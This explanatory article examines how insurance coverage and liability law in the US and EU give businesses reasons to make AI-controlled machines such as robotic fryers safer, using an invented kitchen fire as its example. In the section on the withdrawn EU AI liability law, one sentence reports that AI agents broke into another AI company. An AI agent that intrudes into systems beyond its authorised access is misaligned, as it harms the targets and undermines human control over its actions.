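# Insurance and liability as private incentives for safety in AI-controlled machines, from commercial kitchens to robots

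## What can go wrong with an AI-controlled machine, and which insurance pays?

An AI-controlled machine is a physical product in which a learned model chooses at least some of the movements or actions. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from examples, unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that somebody wrote out. Robotic fryers, warehouse robots, humanoids and driverless taxis can all fit the definition, and the trade press calls them "physical AI". Businesses that use these machines carry insurance, as they do for ovens and forklifts. The insurer takes a regular payment and in return pays for certain losses. Liability law determines who owes compensation to an injured person, and much business insurance exists to pay that compensation.

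Older robots were easier to describe to an insurer because an engineer could list everything they were supposed to do. They mostly repeated heavy or dull tasks in cages, away from people, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). An AI-controlled machine uses sensor readings to choose its actions, including in situations that no programmer foresaw. That can make it safer, since a camera may detect a hand that an older arm would have hit, but testers can only try the situations they think of. In June 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some of them entered closed freeway construction zones and kept driving at speed. Nobody reported an injury. Sonal Madhok, who analyses technology and liability at the Willis Research Network, part of the insurance broker Willis, uses the recall to illustrate how quickly road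 layouts and hazards can change around a machine.

A machine's behaviour can also change after the sale. Software versions and operating limits shift after the insurer has written the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*, so the machine that causes a loss in November may not behave like the one the insurer assessed in January. Many units also share one model. The maker of Flippy, a robotic fry station, advertises this as a benefit in Miso Robotics' *Miso Launches the Newest Flippy* (2025): "Every basket fried generates data that makes the entire fleet smarter." This sales copy doesn't specify how often the software changes, but the same arrangement would also spread a mistake. A design flaw in an ordinary fryer repeats across every unit too, but ordinary fryers wear out at different times, while a bad update can reach every connected machine in one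 night. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one fault causes many insured losses at once.

### Who pays after a grease fire

Robotic fryers are still rare. Miso had 14 Flippy units in restaurants at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier, and a restaurant pays about $5,000 a month for one (Rogelberg 2026, *Meet your new robot fry cooks*). The fire described here is invented and does not refer to any particular maker.

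A restaurant rents a unit in a small shopping strip and a robotic fryer. The manufacturer sends out a software update overnight. At lunch the vision software misjudges how full a basket is, the arm lowers it too fast, and hot oil spills over the rim and reaches the burner. A cook burns both hands trying to shut the machine off. A diner breathes in smoke and falls on the way out. The fire ruins the kitchen, damages the landlord's walls and roof, and closes the restaurant for a month.

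| Loss | Insurance that normally pays | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's treatment and lost wages | Workers' compensation | Restaurant |
| The diner's injury | General liability | Restaurant |
| The building | Property, then possibly the restaurant's general liability | Landlord, restaurant |
| The kitchen equipment and stock | Property | Restaurant |
| A month's lost income | Business interruption | Restaurant |
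| Injury and damage traced to a defect in the fryer | Product liability | Manufacturer |
| Restoring corrupted software and data | Cyber | Restaurant or manufacturer |

How much of this money arrives depends on the details of the insurance contract. AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations*, for example, sets out a year's cover from June 2024 for the neighbourhood associations of Kirkland, Washington, at a premium, or price, of $4,153. Before quoting the premium, the insurer went through underwriting, the decision whether to take on a customer, at what price and on what conditions. The core of the contract is a general liability form that insurers across the United States use. It contains exclusions, which remove classes of losses from cover. Endorsements, which are added forms that change the terms, exclude asbestos, lead and fungus, among other things. None of these endorsements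 concerns robots or AI, although some insurers have begun to attach ones that do.

Under the general liability form, the insurer pays "sums that the insured becomes legally obligated to pay as damages" for injury or property damage, including injury to a diner, and must also defend the business in court. The form excludes most pollution but covers smoke and fumes from a "hostile fire". Two exclusions remove injuries to the insured's own employees, such as a cook, because workers' compensation pays for their medical care and part of their lost wages, whether or not anyone was at fault.

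If the fire damages the building, the landlord's property insurer will usually pay the landlord and may then try to recover the money from the restaurant. The restaurant's general liability policy excludes damage to property the restaurant rents, except for fire damage, which it covers up to a separate and often much lower limit. Suppose the policy covers up to $1 million per accident but only $100,000 for rented premises, and the fire does $400,000 of damage to the rented unit. If the restaurant is legally responsible, its insurer pays $100,000 and the restaurant owes the other $300,000. Damage to the shop next door, which the restaurant doesn't rent, counts against the $1 million limit.

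The restaurant claims for damage to its own equipment on its property insurance, which pays the loss minus the deductible, the part that the customer bears. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays $55,000 of a $60,000 loss. The rented fryer may not be covered at all. The restaurant's general liability form excludes movable property in its care, and if the manufacturer has a policy on the same form, that policy excludes damage to the manufacturer's own product. The fryer therefore needs to be on a property policy, and a rental contract that doesn't make clear who should insure it leaves each side assuming the other did.

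Insurance covers the month of lost income only if the fire did physical damage. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines business interruption as income lost "as a result of property damage to a business facility". If the same update had only frozen the arm for a month, a policy on those terms would pay nothing. PYMNTS describes this gap for factories, where a failed robot can stop a production line without damaging anything.

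### Where the insurers disagree

After the fire, the restaurant's insurer has an incentive to blame the update, while the manufacturer's insurer has one to blame an overfilled basket or a greasy hood. If another company supplied the AI model, its insurer may join the dispute. Madhok describes a similar case in which a humanoid robot drops a box on a contractor, and the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the software developer, the operator or the firm that maintains the sensors. The next section covers the law on who owes what. These disputes delay compensation for the injured diner, and the insurers must pay to find out what the software did. The only evidence may be the machine's own data, which the manufacturer usually holds.

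The standard general liability form excludes damages arising from the loss or corruption of electronic data, which it defines to include software. The exclusion does not apply to bodily injury, so it would not affect the diner's claim if a hacker or a botched update corrupted the fryer's software. But the restaurant's insurer could argue that it bars the landlord's claim. The form's exception for fire damage to rented premises would not help, because it overrides only exclusions c to n, and the data exclusion is p. A court might well reject the insurer's argument, since the damage came from burning oil. But many cyber policies cover lost data and not physical damage, so the restaurant owner could not be sure that either insurer would pay for the wall.

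If the update was at fault, the manufacturer may also have to withdraw every fryer running that software, and the standard form excludes the cost of a recall. If several kitchens burn in the same week, the claims go to many insurers, or one insurer receives several. Insurers protect themselves against large totals by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. Madhok reports that reinsurers are studying cases in which one software fault affects thousands of robots, but concedes that such cases remain speculative. The sums are small with 14 fryers, but could be large with a fleet of 3,871 taxis.

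### How often robots injure people

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims, but few robot injuries are on record. Madhok uses the count from *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, for which Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the Severe Injury Reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, with 93 injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

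Employers file these reports when a work injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The count of 77 therefore leaves out lesser burns and bruises, deaths, damage to property, and anyone who isn't a worker. It would include the cook in the fryer fire if a hospital admitted him, but not the diner. The count also comes without the number of robots, so it can't give an injury rate per machine.

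A larger and newer dataset comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, March 2026), which confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims in the records of Ohio's state-run workers' compensation insurer. The claims cost $8.3 million in total, with a median of $532. Six claims for permanent total disability made up 49% of the total cost, or about $700,000 each. This is a problem for insurers because they can learn little about such rare, expensive claims from years of small ones.

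The study uses "robot-related" broadly. It includes back strains from loading parts, and in 202 of the claims the robot had no power at the time. Fixed-base robots account for 87% of the claims, and the reviewers classed only 34 claims, 3.2%, as involving autonomous or automatic machines. Even those machines may not have used a learned model. Suresh and colleagues give the example of an automated guided vehicle, a kind of driverless factory cart that has followed fixed routes for decades. The vehicle ran over the hand of a worker who was reaching underneath it for a safety switch.

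Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards may be part of the reason. This is plausible, particularly since factories worldwide installed steeply rising numbers of robots each year over much of that period. But the researchers could not calculate claim rates because they had no reliable employee counts, and the data leave out employers that insure themselves, as very large ones in Ohio tend to do. The reported rise in claims in services deserves even less weight, because an increase from six in 2001 to eight in 2020 could easily be due to chance.

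Deaths are rarer and have not fallen. Layne found 41 in the United States from 1992 to 2017, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. In 24 of the 41, someone was doing maintenance, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Kitchen staff would do similar work around a robotic fryer, hurrying at closing time, so this finding may apply to AI-controlled machines better than the totals do. South Korea's figures also come overwhelmingly from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

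Nearly all the evidence concerns factory machines that repeat programmed movements, and none of these studies gives separate results for machines controlled by a learned model. It is unclear whether those machines would be more or less dangerous. Fry stations already burn people, and Rogelberg reports that the newest Flippy cuts staff contact with the equipment by 90%, which should mean fewer burns, but no published injury count confirms this. Even a record with no fires would not prove much yet. If each robotic fryer had a one-in-ten chance of starting a fire in a given year, there would still be about a 23% chance that 14 of them would have no fires that year. Flippy has now cooked more than five million baskets, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026), but that total includes baskets cooked by earlier generations, and Miso has since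 redesigned the machine.

An insurer who cannot price a machine from its history can still ask how it works and set terms. Madhok quotes the legal scholar Anat Lior, who says insurers play a "quasi-regulatory" role when they require customers to reduce risk. For robots, that could mean safety audits or human oversight. The more modest Kirkland policy gives AmGUARD Insurance Company the right to inspect at any time and recommend changes, but it also states, "We do not make safety inspections." Any inspection relates only to whether the customer is insurable and at what price. The disclaimer has one exception, for inspections that certify boilers, pressure vessels and elevators under state or local law.

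Perhaps half a dozen insurers split the cost of the fryer fire, so any one of them that paid to prevent the next fire would save only its own share. Can insurers make such losses rarer?

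## Who is legally responsible when an AI-controlled machine causes harm?

An insurer gains from preventing an accident only if it would otherwise have paid for it, so liability law strongly influences which business the insurer inspects. If an AI-controlled fryer starts a fire that injures a diner, the restaurant, the fryer's manufacturer or the developer of its vision software could have to pay the hospital bill.

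The restaurant is the deployer, the business that uses the machine. Deployers are mostly liable for negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. Manufacturers are mostly liable under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products, and may have to pay even if they were careful.

### Carelessness and defects

To win a negligence claim, the diner must show that the restaurant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable business would have, and injured her as a result. American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an automatic burner cut-off costs $300 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500,000 fire from 0.2% to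 0.1%. The cut-off prevents an expected $500 in losses a year, which is more than it costs, so a restaurant without one is negligent under this formula.

Nobody knows P, the probability of an accident, for a robotic fryer, and a jury would probably look for more ordinary failings, such as a greasy hood or a warning light the staff ignored. Claims over such failings raise the restaurant's general liability premium, and its insurer could check for most of them in an afternoon. It is less clear what a careful restaurant should do about a software update that arrives overnight. The restaurant could easily fry a few test baskets before opening, but few courts would expect it to audit the fryer's vision model.

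In most US states, manufacturers and commercial sellers are strictly liable for defective products, which means that the diner doesn't have to prove carelessness. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. Most states apply the same rule to companies that rent products out, as robotic fryer makers do. Courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked weld on one arm.
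- A design defect is an unreasonable danger in the design itself, which every unit shares.
- A warning defect is a failure to give instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, but a learned model's mistakes rarely fit that category. Every fryer runs a copy of the same software, so when one misjudges a basket, the mistake comes from the design, unless the download corrupted that machine's copy. The diner's lawyer would usually have to argue that the design was defective. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, a comparison that closely resembles the negligence formula. Courts in other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

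An expert can point to the faulty line in a conventional program and write a better one. A learned model stores its behaviour in a very large set of numbers, none of which is the mistake by itself, so the expert would have to show that different training would have prevented this spill. Retraining a model to recognise full baskets may also make it worse at recognising something else. The lawyer might do better to criticise the parts around the model, because a splash guard or a fixed limit on the arm's speed is cheap and an expert can test it on the same machine. The manufacturer's insurer can test it too, so design-defect claims give that insurer a reason to ask about guards even if it can't judge the model.

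Proving the cause is also difficult. The manufacturer may have replaced the software before anyone investigates, and even the old version might behave differently if the camera image changes slightly. Courts sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents don't normally happen without one, but the inference is weaker if the cook overfilled the basket.

The legal scholar Anat Lior sees another problem. Negligence depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and with AI, she argues in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, "We just don't know where to cross the line." This concern seems stronger for software agents than for fryers. Everyone who builds a fryer knows that hot oil burns people, and courts usually require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happens.

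### Why the burned cook sues the manufacturer

Workers' compensation pays an injured cook regardless of who was at fault, and in exchange, US law generally bars the cook from suing the restaurant. Exceptions are narrow; some states, for example, allow a suit if the employer meant to cause harm or failed to buy the required insurance. Workers' compensation pays nothing for pain and suffering, so a cook with scarred hands has good reason to sue the manufacturer, which the bar does not protect.

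Suppose the workers' compensation insurer pays the injured worker $60,000 and he then wins $400,000 from the manufacturer. He normally has to repay the $60,000 out of the award, less a share of his legal costs, so the manufacturer's insurer ends up paying most of the bill. In many states the manufacturer can't make the restaurant pay part of the award, even if poor training played a part in the injury. Some states let the jury subtract the employer's share of the blame from the award.

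Injuries to cooks can therefore raise both the restaurant's workers' compensation premium and the manufacturer's product liability premium. Charging the manufacturer makes some sense, because only the manufacturer can change the model. But most of the US robot deaths described in the previous section happened during maintenance, when the employer decides whether staff cut the power first. If the restaurant's workers' compensation insurer expects to recover its money from the manufacturer, it has less reason to check whether staff do so.

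The businesses can also shift the cost by contract, through an indemnity clause in which one business promises to pay for another's liability. A manufacturer may insist that the restaurant indemnify it against claims arising from the fryer's use, while a national chain may be big enough to demand that the manufacturer indemnify it instead. Many robot installations involve an integrator, a firm that combines the arm, the cameras and the software into a working system. The integrator may have to indemnify both the manufacturer and the restaurant.

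If the restaurant signed such a clause, it could have to cover the cook's $400,000 even though he wasn't allowed to sue it. Its general liability insurer may then have to pay, because the policy form's exclusion for employees' injuries has an exception for liability the business took on in certain contracts. The insurance industry calls this an action-over claim. Some insurers remove this cover with an endorsement, which leaves the restaurant to pay by itself.

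Indemnity clauses can therefore weaken an insurer's influence on safety. The restaurant's insurer can inspect the hood but has no access to the model. The manufacturer's insurer could demand access, but has less reason to because it no longer expects to pay. The manufacturer still bears the cost if the restaurant goes bankrupt after the fire and has no insurance for the claim, so manufacturers often ask customers for proof of insurance. Underwriters have to read the rental contract as well as the machine's manual to know whose accidents they are covering.

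### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) answers several of these questions for the European Union. It replaces rules from 1985 and, like them, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The original text covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

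Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside the fryer or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. If a defective vision model caused the fire, the diner can claim the full amount from either the fryer's manufacturer or the model's developer, who can then dispute how to split it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer. A business that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer, which could include a retailer that builds its own warehouse robots. The developer, the importer and the retailer may all face higher premiums, and their insurers have a new reason to ask how the machine was tested.

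The test for a defect is whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to describe a better design. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble, which courts use to interpret the law, states that a manufacturer stays liable if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by someone operating machinery. Overfilling a basket in the lunch rush is probably such a lapse, so the manufacturer could not simply blame the cook.

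Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. The directive removes this defence for software, updates and missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to send updates is enough to count as control. The manufacturer would therefore be responsible for the overnight update in the fryer fire. Its insurer has reason to examine how the company tests an update, how many machines receive it at once and how quickly the company can withdraw it. But if the restaurant refused to install a safety update, the missing update would be outside the manufacturer's control, so the restaurant's own insurer should ask whether the restaurant installs safety updates.

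A "substantial" modification creates a legally new product. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Updates and continuous learning can both do this. An older fryer may therefore come under the new rules after a big enough update, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. A restaurant chain that retrains the fryer's model without the manufacturer's consent and puts the fryer back into service could become liable as a manufacturer, though its insurer may have set the premium for a business that only cooks food.

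### What the diner has to prove in Europe

The diner still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her with each step that depends on technical evidence. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the fryer was defective.

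The court also presumes a defect if the fryer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Lacking legally required logging equipment counts as breaking such a rule. If the diner has the evidence but still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example, and she would not have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

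All this should make claims easier to win and raise the manufacturer's premium. It also makes records more useful to the insurer defending the claim, because a manufacturer has a chance of rebutting the presumption if it can show which software version was running and what the camera recorded. Without any records, it may lose a case it should have won.

Courts may have to decide how one remaining defence applies to learned models. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. It might argue that no test could have predicted the model's error on this particular basket. The argument looks weak because engineers know that vision models misread unusual images, but courts may disagree about how specific that knowledge has to be. Countries can also remove the defence. Reed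 Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, so an identical fryer may be riskier to insure in Finland than in Germany.

### A burnt restaurant gets little from the directive

Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation under the directive, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. This excludes most of the property damage from the fryer fire.

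| Loss | Can the owner or victim claim under the directive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's burns | Yes | He is a person with an injury |
| The diner's injury | Yes | She is a person with an injury |
| Private furniture in a flat upstairs | Yes | It belongs to a person for private use |
| The kitchen and its stock | No | They have only a professional use |
| The fryer | No | The directive excludes the defective product itself |
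| The restaurant's lost income | No | It follows from damage that the directive excludes |
| A unit let only to the restaurant | Probably not | Its use is professional, even if one person owns it |

A restaurant owner who traded as an individual still could not claim for damage to the kitchen under the directive, because the kitchen would be professional property. The owner could claim for a damaged phone used both at work and at home. If the fryer burned down the kitchen without injuring anyone or damaging private property, nobody would have a claim under the directive.

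An insurer that has paid for a loss can take over its customer's right to recover the money. This is called subrogation, and it gives the insurer only the claims its customer had. A health insurer that paid for the diner's treatment could pursue the manufacturer under the directive, if national law or the contract transferred her right to the insurer. The restaurant's property insurer could not use the directive, because the restaurant had no right under it to pass on.

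The property insurer would have to use national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. In some countries, that is a serious threat to the manufacturer. German courts have required manufacturers to disprove fault since a 1968 case brought by a business claimant, a farmer whose chickens were infected by a vaccine. In most US states, the property insurer can also sue the manufacturer under ordinary product liability law for damage to the kitchen, though usually not for damage to the fryer itself. The directive by itself gives the manufacturer's insurer a reason to care about burned people, but it leaves damage to the kitchen mainly to the property insurer, which has reason to inspect the hood, the wiring and the fire-suppression system.

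Businesses may still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves, but neither a contract nor national law can limit what the manufacturer owes the diner. A small software company can, however, persuade the manufacturer to waive its right to recover money from the company if the software is defective. The European Parliament and Council allowed this to protect innovation by small firms. The manufacturer's insurer then pays for the software company's mistake and cannot recover the money, so it has reason to assess the software company before the manufacturer signs the waiver.

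### Which countries are ready

An EU directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many will miss it. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

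Germany has since written the directive into national law. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline. A court can't normally apply a directive directly against a private company if the country hasn't written it into national law, so an Austrian diner might have to rely on the 1988 Austrian law. The court would interpret that law in line with the new rules as far as possible.

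The directive is supposed to prevent countries from adopting rules stricter or more lenient than its own, but their draft laws already differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the "excessive difficulties" presumption easier to use, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. At least until courts rule, an insurer's single product liability policy for all of Europe covers somewhat different risks in each country.

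### The law that the EU dropped

The product directive does little about careless deployers and doesn't let businesses recover their own losses. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have addressed some of these gaps by making claims based on fault easier to prove. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did, and they could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. Companies as well as individuals could have brought claims under it, including against a business that misused an AI system. It might have raised the restaurant's premium as well as the manufacturer's.

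The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. When the European Parliament debated it again on 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who is not part of that centrist group, argued that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call the charger innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

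Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI, and that parts of it are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The division doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who also sits with the centre-right, was among the members pointing to gaps in the law.

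Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. For physical machines, though, the product directive already provides most of what van Sparrentak asks for, since the law treats a fryer that catches fire much like a charger that explodes. The debate was largely about software, and Stanciuc connects it to an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A new act would probably change more for AI developers than for restaurants, unless it also revived the old proposal's measures to help people bring claims against deployers.

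### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI-controlled machines. State courts apply the rules on negligence and defects described above, and state legislatures add to them. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Proposed federal laws don't yet raise premiums, except perhaps by making underwriters nervous.

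The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. Hawley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and that AI should be no different. A developer would be liable for careless design, poor warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. State law would still apply except where it conflicted with the act.

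A robotic fryer is already a product, so the bill would mainly affect the company that supplied its AI model, whose premium would rise. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and solvent. This would give a restaurant's insurer a new reason to look into the developer's finances. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the suit was filed afterwards. Insurers would dislike this because they can't charge more for policies they have already sold.

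PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as "Introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from their agents.

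Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would tend to raise developers' premiums. The override could lower them if the final wording covered ordinary injury suits, which mostly rest on general state law rather than AI statutes.

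### Would stricter liability be worth its cost?

State courts may get guidance on AI liability before Congress acts. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and US courts often follow its summaries of the law. In October 2024 it approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The principles will set out how existing injury law should apply to AI systems, but they will not bind any court. The institute scheduled a meeting for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft.

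Mark Geistfeld of New York University, the project's reporter, or lead drafter, has doubts about the remedy that many of his colleagues favour. These scholars expect defects and negligence in AI to be very hard to prove, so they want strict enterprise liability, under which a company that distributes AI commercially pays for the injuries the AI causes even if nobody can prove a defect. The company would then have a strong reason to make its product safe, and its liability insurance would compensate the victims. Its premium would rise with every injury, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect anything that might lead to one.

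In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that this account leaves out the cost of insuring people twice. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the manufacturer's liability insurance also covers their hospital bills, customers pay for that second coverage through higher prices. Strict liability would produce many more such payments. Suppose it prevented $100 of injuries per fryer each year but added $250 to the total cost of insurance. The people the rule was meant to protect would be $150 worse off, even though the fryers were safer.

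This is a good argument against assuming that more liability is always better, and it may apply especially to workplaces, where workers' compensation already covers the people most likely to get hurt. But the $250 has to be a net figure. If health and workers' compensation insurers recover their payments from the manufacturer's insurer, their own premiums should fall, and the waste is the cost of lawyers and paperwork plus any remaining double payments. Geistfeld's conclusion depends on whether this net cost is larger than the safety benefit, which is just as hard to estimate. The injury records for robots can't be used to estimate either one for machines that run on learned models.

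Other scholars worry that insurers will refuse to cover AI liability, but Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that these fears will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and Abraham and Sharkey expect AI-specific policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but Geistfeld's objection would still stand because it concerns the price of the insurance, and a higher price makes a manufacturer more careful only if being careful lowers the price.

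## When does insurance make a business more careful, and when less?

Taking more care lowers a business's premium only if the insurer can see the difference. If a restaurant pays the same premium whether its hood is clean or greasy, and the insurer would pay for a fire, the restaurant has less reason to clean the hood than if it were uninsured. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss.

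Many people once considered this a good reason to forbid liability insurance. The Soviet Union banned it completely, and objections persisted into the twentieth century in some European countries, according to Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). But by 1990, insurers were paying about 93.5% of liability compensation in the United States. Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes an American business careful therefore depends largely on what its insurer does.

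Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, developed much of the theory. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compared insurers that have information about their customers' behaviour with insurers that don't. The example below uses his method with numbers that suit a commercial kitchen.

### A $6,000 safety measure

Suppose a fryer accident costs $1,000,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A second sensor that shuts off the burner costs $6,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. This lowers the expected harm from $20,000 a year to $10,000, so the sensor is worth its cost.

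The firm will install it only if the firm itself saves more than $6,000. Assume for now that the firm owes compensation for every accident, even if it was careful, that its owner cares only about average costs, and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| The firm | Its yearly saving from the sensor | Does it install the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with several million dollars in assets | $10,000 | Yes |
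| Uninsured, with $300,000 in assets | $3,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can see the sensor for free | $10,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, and checking costs $5,000 a year | $5,000 | No |

The firm with $300,000 is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and so too little reason to prevent it. An accident can't cost it more than $300,000, so the sensor lowers its expected loss only from $6,000 to $3,000. The sensor reduces the probability of an accident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself only if an accident would cost the firm more than $600,000.

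With a flat premium, the firm pays $20,000 a year with or without the sensor. If the insurer can see the sensor, it can charge $10,000 to firms that have one and $20,000 to firms that don't. The firm then spends $6,000 on the sensor to save $10,000, as a rich uninsured firm would, and the owner no longer risks ruin.

If the insurer has to spend $5,000 a year on checking, it must charge a firm with a sensor $15,000. The firm then saves only $5,000 on its premium, less than the sensor's $6,000 cost, so it doesn't install one. That is sensible, because the sensor and the check together cost $11,000 and prevent $10,000 of harm. But a rich uninsured firm would have installed the sensor without anyone checking, so here insurance has made the kitchen more dangerous. The insured firm would install the sensor only if checking cost less than $4,000 a year.

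### Cheaper ways to check

An insurer can save money by investigating only the customers who make a claim. It accepts the firm's statement on the application that it has a sensor, charges $10,000, and refuses to pay a claim if it finds there was no sensor. Shavell points out that this gives the firm the same incentive as an inspection in advance. If every customer has a sensor, only 1% of them have an accident each year, so a $5,000 investigation costs an average of $50 per customer.

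The threat of a refused claim works less well against a poor firm. A firm with $300,000 that lies on its application saves $6,000 a year on the sensor and takes a 2% chance of losing everything it owns, an average loss of about $6,000. If the insurer refuses to pay the claim, the victims could go without $700,000 of their compensation.

Insurers can also leave the customer with part of the loss. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A firm with full cover has no reason to take the precaution if the insurer can't see whether it has. But a firm with only $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000 itself, so the precaution saves it $1,200 on average, more than it costs. The premium for this policy is $4,200, compared with $10,000 for full cover, so the firm may well prefer it.

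Partial cover would be less useful for the fryer. The firm would have to bear more than $600,000 of the loss for the sensor to pay for itself, and a $5,000 deductible adds only $50 a year to its incentive. Experience rating, which sets a customer's premium by its own past losses, has the same problem. A fire would have to raise the firm's later premiums by more than $600,000 in total, and a small restaurant could close before paying them.

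### Why a poor firm doesn't buy full cover

A firm with $300,000 and no insurance or sensor loses an average of $6,000 a year to accidents. Full cover would cost it $20,000, or $16,000 including the price of the sensor if the insurer gave the discount. Most of the premium would pay for the $700,000 of harm that the firm couldn't have paid for itself. A cautious owner might buy some cover, but probably not full cover.

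The requirement to insure therefore has to come from someone else, such as a landlord, a franchise chain, the company that rents out the fryer, or the government. According to Shavell, compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers can't, the requirement may make firms less careful, because a firm that was worried about losing its $300,000 no longer has that money at risk. Forbidding insurance could make such firms more careful, although their owners would bear more risk.

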